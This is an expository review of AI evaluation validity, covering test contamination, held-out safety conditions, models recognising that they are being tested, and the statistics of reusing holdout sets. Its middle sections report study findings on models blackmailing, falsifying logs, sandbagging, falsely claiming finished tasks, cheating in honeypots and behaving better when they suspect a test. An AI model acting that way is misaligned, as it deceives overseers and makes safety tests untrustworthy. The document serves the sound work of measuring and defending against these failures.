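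These figures show a difference from the roughly 11,000 pairs of answers used for safety training, but they don't cover the earlier training data of the underlying Llama, Qwen and Yi models. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so some of these models may have been trained on web pages that contain it.

A high AUC does not even rule out direct copies. Suppose that 37 of 440 test prompts are also in the training data, as *PsychoSafe* found, and that the classifier separates all the others perfectly. It does no better than chance on the copies, so the AUC is (403 × 1 + 37 × 0.5) ÷ 440, or about 0.96. A benchmark with 8% of its prompts leaked into training could score about as well as HEx-PHI, so the classifier test needs to be paired with an item-by-item search for copies.

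### A training set with known gaps

The third method is to control the training data, so that the evaluator knows what is missing. Feng and colleagues did this for MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark for guard models, which read an AI assistant's conversations and flag unsafe ones. Developers train commercial guard models on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues trained their own on 85,164 labeled conversations and left out seven kinds of failure. They then had a language model search samples of the training data for each held-out kind's defining feature. It usually flagged less than 1% of the sampled data, and most of those matches were errors.

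They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, and measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that it caught. They also tried adding two detectors of unfamiliar input. One measures how surprising the text is to a model trained on safe conversations. The other, based on Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the guard model's internal activations are from their usual range. The researchers chose the weight of the detectors on familiar data only, so the held-out failures had no influence on it. For a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, the results were:

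| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
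| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven held-out kinds | 31.3% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues' published averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, are higher because they include the familiar conversations. An ordinary hold-out would have produced only the first row. When the researchers trained on six of the kinds and tested on the seventh, the added variety clearly helped with some kinds, such as scheming and hidden tool use, but not with most.

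Some of these failures may reflect how "unsafe" was defined more than poor transfer. The training labels measured how much harmful intent a response showed, so a guard model that learned them well would not necessarily flag a program with a security hole. The benchmark also doesn't control what was in the pretraining data, which came from the web and no doubt included a good deal about flattery and deceit. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behavior counts as unsafe mostly in later training, and the low recall supports this. Still, "unseen" here means missing from the safety training, whereas the 2024 CLIP study removed renditions from all of the model's training data. Few groups could afford to do that with a large language model.

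### Why distance is not enough

A condition can be easy to distinguish from the training data and still be a poor test. Of the three benchmarks that Kumar and colleagues used, AdvBench was the most separable from the training data. Yet after standard safety training, two of their three models gave fewer harmful answers on AdvBench than on either of the others, while the Qwen model gave the most there. The style of the prompts may explain this. The paper's AdvBench examples are commands, such as an order to outline a plan for stealing company data, while its examples from the training data are questions. A classifier could separate the two by grammar alone, although the right response to both is to refuse.

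The harm categories in the same study are more informative. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. After standard training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of these prompts, compared with 16.5% of prompts from the better-covered categories.

Feng and colleagues give an even clearer example of inputs that are far from the training data but have the same correct verdict. They translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which changed nearly every word. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis detector added, it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6%. The detector measured the Swahili set as extremely far from training, but passing this test shows only that a guard model can ignore the language.

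The opposite also happens. XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal, pairs safe prompts that look dangerous with unsafe prompts that use the same sentence templates but require the opposite response. *PsychoSafe* reports that its fine-tuned model refused 17% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 59% before fine-tuning, even though it did well on requests like those in its training data.

The false reports about tools in MOOD are an example of a useful gap between training and test data. Every tool call in the training data succeeded and was labeled "safe", so a guard model could have learned either that honest reports are safe or that tool calls are safe. The test conversations, in which a call fails and the assistant claims that it worked, distinguish between these rules, as the displaced coin did in CoinRun. The guard model caught 0.6% of them. An evaluator can find such a condition by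 looking for wrong rules that fit the training data, then use distance measures to check that the data don't already contain similar examples.

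## When the model knows what tests look like

The third premise of a transfer claim is that the system passed for some reason other than recognizing that it was being tested. Searching the training data for copies of the test cannot establish this, because a model can learn a lot about tests in general without having been trained on that one.

Suppose evaluators invent a company, its employees and an inbox to test whether an email assistant would blackmail an executive who plans to replace it. If the inbox leaked into the training data, the assistant may remember it. If the training data include papers and blog posts about AI evaluation, the assistant may know that such tests often give a model a goal, threaten that goal and leave a secret within reach. It may also recognize during the run that this inbox is staged. Knowing how tests are built makes recognition easier, but a model with that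 knowledge can still miss the cues in a well-made test. Recognition doesn't require that knowledge either, since a model can notice that every email has the same timestamp without knowing anything about evaluations.

### New items in an old format

Anthropic has a similar set of tests, called Agentic Misalignment. An expanded version has three families of scenarios, in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it withheld the full results. According to its explanation, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the model wrote that it was in a test in many clear cases across all three families. Because the suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model also recognized the variants where it didn't write this. Anthropic therefore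 did not trust the suite to represent how the model would behave in similar real situations.

Every variant was a new item, and the problem would remain even if none had leaked. As with the original CoinRun levels, adding more variants would not help, because a model that never blackmails anyone and a model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like an evaluation would act the same on all of them. Distinguishing the two models requires a condition with the same temptation but without the familiar signs of a test.

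A model can learn the signs of a test from examples, which is distributional contamination. It might also learn them from descriptions, even if its training data contains no test-like items.

### Training models on descriptions of tests

Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, tested whether descriptions are enough. They generated about 106 million tokens (word fragments) of synthetic documents, with roughly 15 million on each of seven traits of evaluations: verifiable structure, conflicting goals, ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, inconsistent environments, placeholders and unusual access. They then further trained three open models to predict the next token in these documents, as in pretraining.

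Further training can change a model's behavior whatever the text is about, so the researchers trained control copies of Qwen3 and GLM 4.7 Flash on random web text. For Nemotron, the published control is the "type hints" version from earlier research, which had also been trained on synthetic documents.

The table shows selected results. AgentHarm consists of harmful tasks for agents with tools. The researchers ran StrongREJECT with a jailbreak. OR-Bench Hard contains harmless prompts that look harmful, so a lower figure is better. The last column gives the rate of harmful actions among responses that were not refusals.

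| Model and further training | Refused, AgentHarm | Refused, StrongREJECT | Refused, OR-Bench Hard | Harmful actions, Agentic Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, none | 9.7% | 38.3% | 4.5% | 39.7% |
| Nemotron, trait documents | 30.7% | 55.9% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Nemotron, type hints | 16.5% | 18.6% | 6.5% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3, none | 8.0% | 24.0% | 8.8% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3, trait documents | 22.7% | 33.9% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
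| Qwen3, web text | 5.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 41.7% |
| GLM, none | 50.0% | 95.5% | 26.1% | 18.7% |
| GLM, trait documents | 43.4% | 85.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |
| GLM, web text | 44.9% | 95.2% | 43.5% | 8.0% |

Nemotron changed the most. Its refusals on AgentHarm tripled, and its harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment almost disappeared. The type-hints version also improved on both, but by less. The trait documents made Nemotron refuse harmless prompts nearly three times as often, so part of the effect may be a general readiness to refuse.

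The evidence from Qwen3 is clearer. Web text made the model refuse fewer harmful prompts on every benchmark, while the trait documents made it refuse more harmful prompts on most benchmarks without making it refuse more harmless ones.

GLM is a partial counterexample. After training on the trait documents, it refused less often on both AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, while the control, training on random web text, made almost no difference to its StrongREJECT refusals. Its harmful actions on Agentic Misalignment fell by more than half, but they fell just as far after training on web text, so that improvement is no evidence that knowledge about tests had an effect. GLM did improve more than its control on the AgentHarm tasks it did not refuse, where its average harm score fell from 49.5 to 36.5 out of 100, compared with 52.0 after training on web text. Overall, the effect looks real in two model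 families and inconsistent in the third.

Deckenbach and colleagues also checked whether the safer behavior depended on the models writing that they were in a test. A language model graded each response's reasoning for such remarks and agreed with a human annotator 87% of the time. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the trait-trained Nemotron was still safer than the original on five of six benchmarks, and its refusal rate was 8.9 points higher on average. Qwen3 was safer on four, with an average gain of 9.1 points. Discarding every response that mentions a test would therefore leave most of this problem in place.

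It is less clear that the scores are inflated. They are inflated only if behavior improved less in real use than on the benchmarks, and the published results cover only benchmarks. Documents about ethical dilemmas and harmful requests might make a model more careful everywhere. One benchmark, Triggers, has separate results for hypothetical and real scenarios. If the documents had taught the models only to behave well in tests, refusals should have risen mainly in the hypothetical scenarios. That happened with Nemotron (8.5 points, compared with 0.5 in the real ones), but Qwen3's refusals rose by 15 points in both. The experiment also concentrated the documents at the end of training, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes such documents with an enormous amount of other text.

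### Recognition in frontier models

A model can come to recognize tests through reinforcement learning as well as by reading about them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined versions of the company's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. Although this training included no alignment tests, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share of runs with such statements stayed at zero.

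They also track metagaming, a broader category that covers reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario's story. They prefer this category because the model often used words like "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably, which made it hard to tell what situation the model thought it was in. Metagaming also rose on capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since it also occurred in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

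More metagaming did not reliably mean better behavior. A model can correctly identify an alignment test and wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience to a harmful instruction. The table gives the change in three tests from late in that training to the released o3. In the two tests with figures for both measures, metagaming and misaligned actions rose or fell together:

| Test | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misaligned actions |
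|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |

The log test looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model now behaves well for the intended reasons or has stopped writing down its reasoning about the test.

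Other evidence suggests that models usually recognize a test without saying so in writing. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites testing of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed any awareness of them in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The 80% figure would be more informative with the share of real conversations that the model mistakes for tests, since a model that called everything a test would score 100%.

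For later models, Anthropic also checks internal activations for signs that the model recognizes a test. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that they made about as many written remarks about testing as earlier models did. Anthropic then used a tool that translates activations into sentences. In one long simulated conversation, an emotionally dependent user asked Mythos 5.1 to make major life decisions, and the model declined and recommended a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the readouts described the exchange as a scored exercise. In other runs, the readouts showed that the model considered the environment fake and the request a test of refusal, but complied anyway. These examples come mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they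 do not show how common either pattern is.

The system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, does give a rate. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of the model's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 requires that the readouts connect the recognition to a concrete choice by the model. But cheema objects that the card hardly estimates the direction or size of the effect on behavior. This is a strong objection because, as the Mythos 5.1 examples show, the recognition could make the model's choices better or worse, so a reader cannot use the 43% to correct the safety scores.

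A matched pair can measure the effect directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran models in a honeypot, a staged situation that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave, here by taking a forbidden shortcut. Some runs used the original prompt, and others added a line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%. The line may have worked partly as a hint about what the user wanted, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Across a whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5, but it still exploited the flaws in an ordinary coding task that wasn't designed as a honeypot. One task is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with some of the improvement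 being specific to honeypots.

### Tests built from real usage

One remedy is to build the test from real conversations, which evaluators call a production evaluation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, removes identifying information, deletes the old model's answer and has the new model write another. Graders then count how often undesired behavior occurs.

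GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of the items in traditional tests such as the coding benchmark SWE-Bench. The forecasts were fairly accurate. Across about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of undesired behavior, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. OpenAI has since applied the method to its coding agents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such a forecast.

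Replaying conversations is a poor way to detect rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method also simulates only a single response and relies partly on the model's written reasoning to detect misbehavior.

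Replaying past conversations is also closer to a random hold-out than to a held-out condition. The conversations come from people who were using the previous model, so they don't include situations that arise only from the new model's abilities. Replay is therefore good evidence about ordinary use in the near future, but not about anything new. Because users' permission allows their conversations to be used to improve the models, the developer has to make sure that the sampled conversations are not also used in training.

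Outside evaluators usually cannot get such data. OpenAI tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. At that error, the method is still usable for spotting large changes.

### Realism as a design requirement

Most held-out conditions for safety have to be invented, because the situations of interest are rare or have not happened yet. An evaluator can still require that the model not treat the invented condition differently from real use. The right baseline is the rate at which the model labels real conversations as tests, which was 5.4% for GPT-5.2. Ivanov, a researcher who builds tests for scheming, likewise says the aim is that models cannot tell tests from real use, and that some suspicion during real use is an acceptable by-product.

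For agents, realism depends on the tools as well as the text. OpenAI took 120,000 recorded sessions of its employees' coding agents and used a language model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge trying to tell a real session from a simulated one mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, after OpenAI gave the model the code repository as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some systems.

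An evaluator can combine realism with novelty by starting from a real conversation and changing one feature, as Fail2Drive does with its routes. The evaluator then has to check both the original and the changed version for realism, because the change may look staged. For example, adding an implausibly convenient secret to a real inbox makes the inbox implausible.

Passing such a check leaves two problems open. The judge or the model may fail to report a cue that still affects behavior. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also point out that a model may behave well in real use only where it expects monitoring. A test that looks exactly like monitored use doesn't show how such a model would act when it believed nobody was watching.

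### Keeping the protocol out of training

Deckenbach and colleagues recommend holding out the protocol as well as the items, so that a model never trains on documents describing how evaluators will test it. They compare this to psychological testing, where researchers keep the hypothesis from participants. A team can do this easily for a new test by delaying publication of the design until it has finished using the test.

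Removing what is already public is much harder. Descriptions of safety tests appear in papers, news stories and forum posts, and the attempts to remove sketches from CLIP's training data showed how much a filter can leave behind. It is also uncertain how much filtering would help, because scores mostly rose when the experiment added documents, but nobody has trained a model without such documents to see whether its scores fall. Filtering also would not affect what o3 picked up during reinforcement learning.

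### Probes of internal activations

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to tell tests from real use. It covered six open models, and the best probe for each had an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from every stage of training, the signal was already present after pretraining. It grew stronger when the models learned to imitate example answers and then stayed level. This is consistent with models picking up some of the signal from web text.

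A probe may be detecting something simpler than the model's recognition that it is being tested. If the tests in the probe's training data are multiple-choice questions and the real conversations are not, the probe can separate them by format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats this as a separate question from whether models detect tests at all, and argues that a safety claim should specify which kind of awareness was measured.

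Evaluators can also suppress the signal, as Anthropic did in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing behavior with and without the signal most directly measures how much recognition contributes to a score. However, *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that a model's behavior depends on how its reasoning frames the test, and concluded that reducing awareness overall is an unreliable target. A model may comply with a request if it thinks the request tests ability, but refuse if it thinks the request tests safety. Suppressing both beliefs could leave the average score unchanged even though each had a large effect.

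## What repeated testing on the same sample gives away

A developer can keep every test item secret, use a model that cannot recognize tests, and still report a score that is too high. Suppose the developer tests its driving agent on 1,000 hidden traffic situations from the held-out town, changes something, tests again on the same 1,000, and keeps each change that raises the score. After enough rounds, the agent fits those 1,000 situations better than it fits the rest of the town. Testing again on the same held-out sample after making changes that depend on earlier results is called adaptive reuse. It violates the fourth premise of a transfer claim, that nobody used results on the held-out condition to choose models, methods or conditions. Testing on fresh situations from the same town would reveal the problem, but not whether the developer had tuned the agent to the town as a whole.

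### The error of one test and of a thousand

Even a single honest test has some error. Let *p* be a model's true accuracy, over all the items that the condition could supply, and let *s* be its score on *n* items drawn independently at random. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the score is off by more than a margin ε:

probability that |*s* − *p*| > ε is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²*n*)

Setting this limit to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a margin that holds with at least 95% probability:

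ε = √(ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2*n*))

With 1,000 items, ε = √(3.69 ÷ 2,000) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

Now suppose the team tests *k* models and fixed all of them before it saw any score. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule called the union bound. The limit for all *k* scores together is therefore *k* times as large, and the margin becomes:

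ε = √(ln(2*k* ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2*n*))

For 1,000 models this is √(10.6 ÷ 2,000) = 0.073, or 7.3 points. For a million models it is only 9.4 points, because the formula depends on the logarithm of *k*. Testing many more models therefore raises the figure only slightly, as long as the team chose them all in advance.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this calculation and explain when it fails. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model chosen independently of the sample. Once a developer has seen a score, the next model may depend on that score, and therefore on the particular items in the test, so the inequality no longer applies to it.

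### A majority vote of coin flips

An extreme example shows how large the error can become. A test has 1,000 yes-or-no items whose correct answers are coin flips, so no method can do better than 50% on new items. An analyst submits 500 lists of random guesses and sees the score of each. The analyst then swaps yes and no in every list that scored below half, and submits the majority answer to each item across all 500 lists.

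A random list gets 500 items right on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000 ÷ 2 = 15.8 items. Its average distance from 500 is √(2/π) = 0.80 standard deviations, or 12.6 items. After the inversions, every list has at least 500 items right, so the average score rises to 512.6 items, or 51.26%.

That is a tiny advantage, but the vote adds it up. On any one item, each of the 500 lists is right with a probability of 0.5126, almost independently of the others. The expected number of correct votes is 256.3, with a standard deviation of √500 ÷ 2 = 11.2. The majority is right if more than 250 votes are correct. The expected number exceeds 250 by 6.3 votes, or 0.56 standard deviations, and a normal variable stays above that line 71% of the time. The vote therefore scores about 71% on the test, although its true accuracy is 50%. In general:

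expected score ≈ Φ(√(2*k* ÷ (π*n*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *k* is the number of random lists and *n* is the number of items. The score depends only on the ratio *k*/*n*. With 100 items, 50 lists give a score of 71% and 100 lists give 79%.

For 501 models fixed in advance, the margin would be 7.0 points. The error here is 21 points, even though only the last submission depended on earlier scores. The analyst used just one bit from each score, whether it was above or below half, but 500 such bits can lead to 2⁵⁰⁰ different final votes, and a union bound has to cover all of them. The resulting margin of 42 points is valid but too wide to be useful.

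Many developers keep the small changes that raised a score and combine them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst doing something similar in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the label. The analyst picked 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and built a classifier from their votes. The classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets but only 50% accurate on fresh data.

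*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), the same team's founding paper on the subject, describes how the required sample size grows with the number of questions. It grows logarithmically if the questions are fixed in advance, but linearly if they are adaptive and answered with exact averages. If the evaluator adds a little random noise to every answer, the sample size for adaptive questions grows roughly with the square root of their number. Noise helps because it hides accidental features of the sample that an analyst would otherwise overfit to, while large real differences remain visible.

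### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout. Developers may do what they like with the training set, but they can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm:

1. The evaluator sets a threshold (4 points in the experiment) and a budget, then adds random noise to the threshold.
2. When a developer submits a model, the algorithm computes its score on the training set and on the holdout set.
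3. If the scores differ by less than the threshold, again with fresh noise, the algorithm returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout score plus noise, draws new noise for the threshold and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget is gone, the algorithm stops answering.

The guarantee covers up to *m* adaptively chosen questions. With a probability of at least 1 − β, every answer is within a tolerance τ of the truth, until the number of questions on which the training score was misleading reaches a set limit *B*. The holdout size this requires grows only with the logarithm of *m* and roughly with the square root of *B*. Most questions therefore add little to the required size, which increases mainly with the number of questions where developers had overfitted. In the experiment with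 the useless attributes, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its reports were off by no more than about 4 points.

The theorem's guarantee requires far more holdout items than a small test has. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula requires about 1.7 million holdout items, so an evaluator with 1,000 cannot cite the theorem. The experiment worked with 10,000, at settings looser than the proof needs, so the method may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

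Another difficulty is that held-out conditions use up Thresholdout's budget quickly. The algorithm saves its budget when training and holdout scores agree, as they usually do if both sets come from the same distribution, but in a held-out condition a gap is expected. SimLingo's success rate on Fail2Drive was 24 points lower on the shifted routes, so nearly every question about such a model would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the first estimate need not come from the training set. An evaluator could therefore draw two samples from the held-out condition, give one to developers and protect the other with the algorithm. The drawback is that developers would learn what the condition looks like from the open sample.

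### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where developers want to know who is ahead and don't need an accurate score for every submission. It needs no training set and, in its basic form, no noise:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size, say 2 points.
2. For each new model, the algorithm computes the error rate on the hidden items.
3. If this is lower than the best published error rate by more than the step, the algorithm rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new best.
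4. Otherwise it publishes the old best again, so the developer learns only that the new model was not clearly better.

After *k* submissions tested on *n* items, the published value is guaranteed, with high probability, to differ from the lowest true error rate among those submissions by at most a constant times (log(*kn*) ÷ *n*)^(1/3). This holds however the submissions depend on earlier answers.

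The proof repairs the union bound by applying it to fewer models. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by a full step only a limited number of times, at most about 50 if each step is 2 percentage points. When it doesn't fall by a full step, the answer repeats the previous one and reveals almost nothing. So relatively few sequences of answers are possible, and a developer could have been led to submit relatively few models. A union bound over those models is much smaller than one over all 2⁵⁰⁰ majority votes.

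With few items, this guarantee is weak too. For 1,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the best step size gives a margin of about 36 points at 95% confidence. The Ladder did better in experiments. Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard of 4,000 random labels with a majority vote like the one above. An ordinary leaderboard soon showed a large bias, while a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size stayed within the error expected from the same number of random submissions. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle machine-learning contest, this version produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

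Later work found limits to the Ladder. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, built a different attack that strongly biases the original Ladder, and a version of the Ladder with added noise that resists the attack. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considered a participant with several accounts, each with its own Ladder, and found that the required sample size grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company has much the same problem if five of its teams each get separate feedback on the same safety test.

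### What happened on real benchmarks

In practice, heavy reuse has done less damage than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reported results on new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The researchers followed the original procedures closely. Accuracy dropped significantly on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because their developers had longer to adapt to the old test, but those models lost the least.

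*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, from the same year, covered over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Competitors see their scores on one part of the hidden data throughout, and a second part, used once, decides the final ranking. The paper compared scores on the two parts and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although the founding paper on adaptive analysis had cited Kaggle as a place where overfitting was frequent. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle (2025) say in their position paper, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, that these findings deeply surprised them. They now regard leakage as the bigger problem.

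Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is that models trained on the same benchmark make similar predictions, so a thousand of them reveal much less about the test set than a thousand random lists of predictions would. The other, which Blum and Hardt suggest, is that developers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm themselves.

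The most direct measurement is recent. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks to see what happens when developers choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by looking at the test set. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with random settings. They picked one winner by its score on a separate validation set and another by its score on the test set, then compared the two winners' test scores. The difference is the inflation due to tuning on the test. They did this 30 times for each of eight model designs per benchmark. The table shows three of the benchmarks:

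| Benchmark | Average inflation, by model design | Runs with no inflation | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48.3% | None |
| MNIST-1D (digits as one-dimensional signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 41.2% | None |
| MRPC (recognizing paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 12.9% | One neighboring pair |

The inflation was statistically significant for every design, but it was usually smaller than the variation from one run to the next, and it never changed which design ranked first. In most runs without inflation, the same settings had won on both sets. Fregonara and colleagues also re-tested the CIFAR-10 winners on new images. The versions chosen on the test set did no better than the others there, so their earlier advantage had come from the particular sample.

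Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they report it. This goes further than their experiment supports for most development work. They used random search with 30 trials, which is about the mildest form of reuse because no trial depends on an earlier result. They acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier scores could produce larger gaps, and that their figures cover a single search, whereas many groups may reuse a benchmark for years.

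### Many criteria, many winners

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) challenges one of the reassuring explanations. The Ladder reveals little because few submissions set a new record, but with several criteria, many more submissions can be the best at something. In one of the paper's examples, three models have error rates of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10% on two criteria. The first is best for a user who cares only about the first criterion, the third for one who cares only about the second, and the middle one for a user who weights both equally. A leaderboard that serves all three users has to release information about all three models.

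They prove how much larger a sample this can require in the worst case. In their setting, users may weight the criteria as they like, and the leaderboard must accurately report the best score under each weighting. For a fixed number of criteria, the required sample grows with log *k*, as it does for submissions fixed in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches a sufficiently large multiple of log *k*, the sample must grow with √*k*. When the number of submissions rises from 1,000 to a million, log *k* doubles, while √*k* grows by a factor of about 32. The √*k* growth remains even if the leaderboard names only the winner and gives no scores.

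To see whether this matters outside the proof, Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They submitted routers, which send each prompt to one of two existing models according to a random rule. After submitting up to 32,768 routers, they built a final one that followed the majority vote of the rules that had done well. They compared two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback revealed a router's overall score only if it set a new record. Pareto feedback revealed a router's score on every criterion, unless an earlier router was at least as good on all of them and better on one.

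They ran 250 trials per benchmark and recorded the largest difference in each trial between the best published score and the best score on held-out items. The 90th percentile of this gap, averaged over the four benchmarks, was 8.36 points with Pareto feedback and 4.14 with scalar feedback. The rate of false winners, final routers that ranked first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones, was 95.2% with Pareto feedback and 48.5% with scalar feedback. The difference between Pareto and scalar feedback ranged from 99.2% against 0.8% on HELM Lite to 88.4% against 76.0% on LiveBench. No final router ranked first on held-out items in any trial.

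These were deliberate attacks that used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. But their result means that good experience with single-score leaderboards is weak evidence about tests with many scores.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Developers can get an inflated score by testing many versions and publishing only the best. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

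To measure the benefit of repeated submissions, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The published error margins were about 21 points either way, so chance alone could easily produce this 17-point difference, and anyone who can choose which score to report can benefit from it. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above its true level on average. Two different versions of a larger model were 38 points apart, with nine models between them, but some of that difference may be real.

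Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize, and they began the study after concluding that the site was showing one of their models too rarely. The experiment with identical copies does not depend on their view of the site's motives. It also shows that fresh data alone do not solve the problem. Each variant on Chatbot Arena gets new votes, so nobody reuses a sample in the strict sense, but the highest of many noisy scores is still too high on average. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many versions the company tested. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and cap the number of private variants.

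### Which evidence applies to safety tests

Most of the reassuring evidence is about rankings, while a transfer claim usually depends on an absolute rate. If tuning on the test adds a point to every model's accuracy, the ranking stays the same. But suppose a company tests 30 versions of a model on the same 1,000 items, and each version's true rate of harmful actions is 1%. If the versions fail on different items, the best of them will show only about four failures, so the company would report a rate of 0.4%. The error is smaller when more of the versions fail on the same items.

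Safety tests also tend to be small. A test of 100 items has a margin of error of 13.6 points for one model, or 23 points if the margin must hold for all of 1,000 models fixed in advance. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes. Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment suite has many more items, but they are variants of three core scenarios, so they carry much less information than as many independent items would.

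A case from medical imaging suggests that small gains from tuning on so few items often don't carry over to new ones. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, analyzed his own entry in a Kaggle contest with 103 public test images and 206 private ones. He had made 20 late corrections and measured their effects on the public images. Only nine had an effect in the same direction on the private images, about as many as expected by chance. One large correction, for the shape of the pixels, helped on both sets. This is only one entry, but it fits the theory, since most of the small public effects were within the range of chance.

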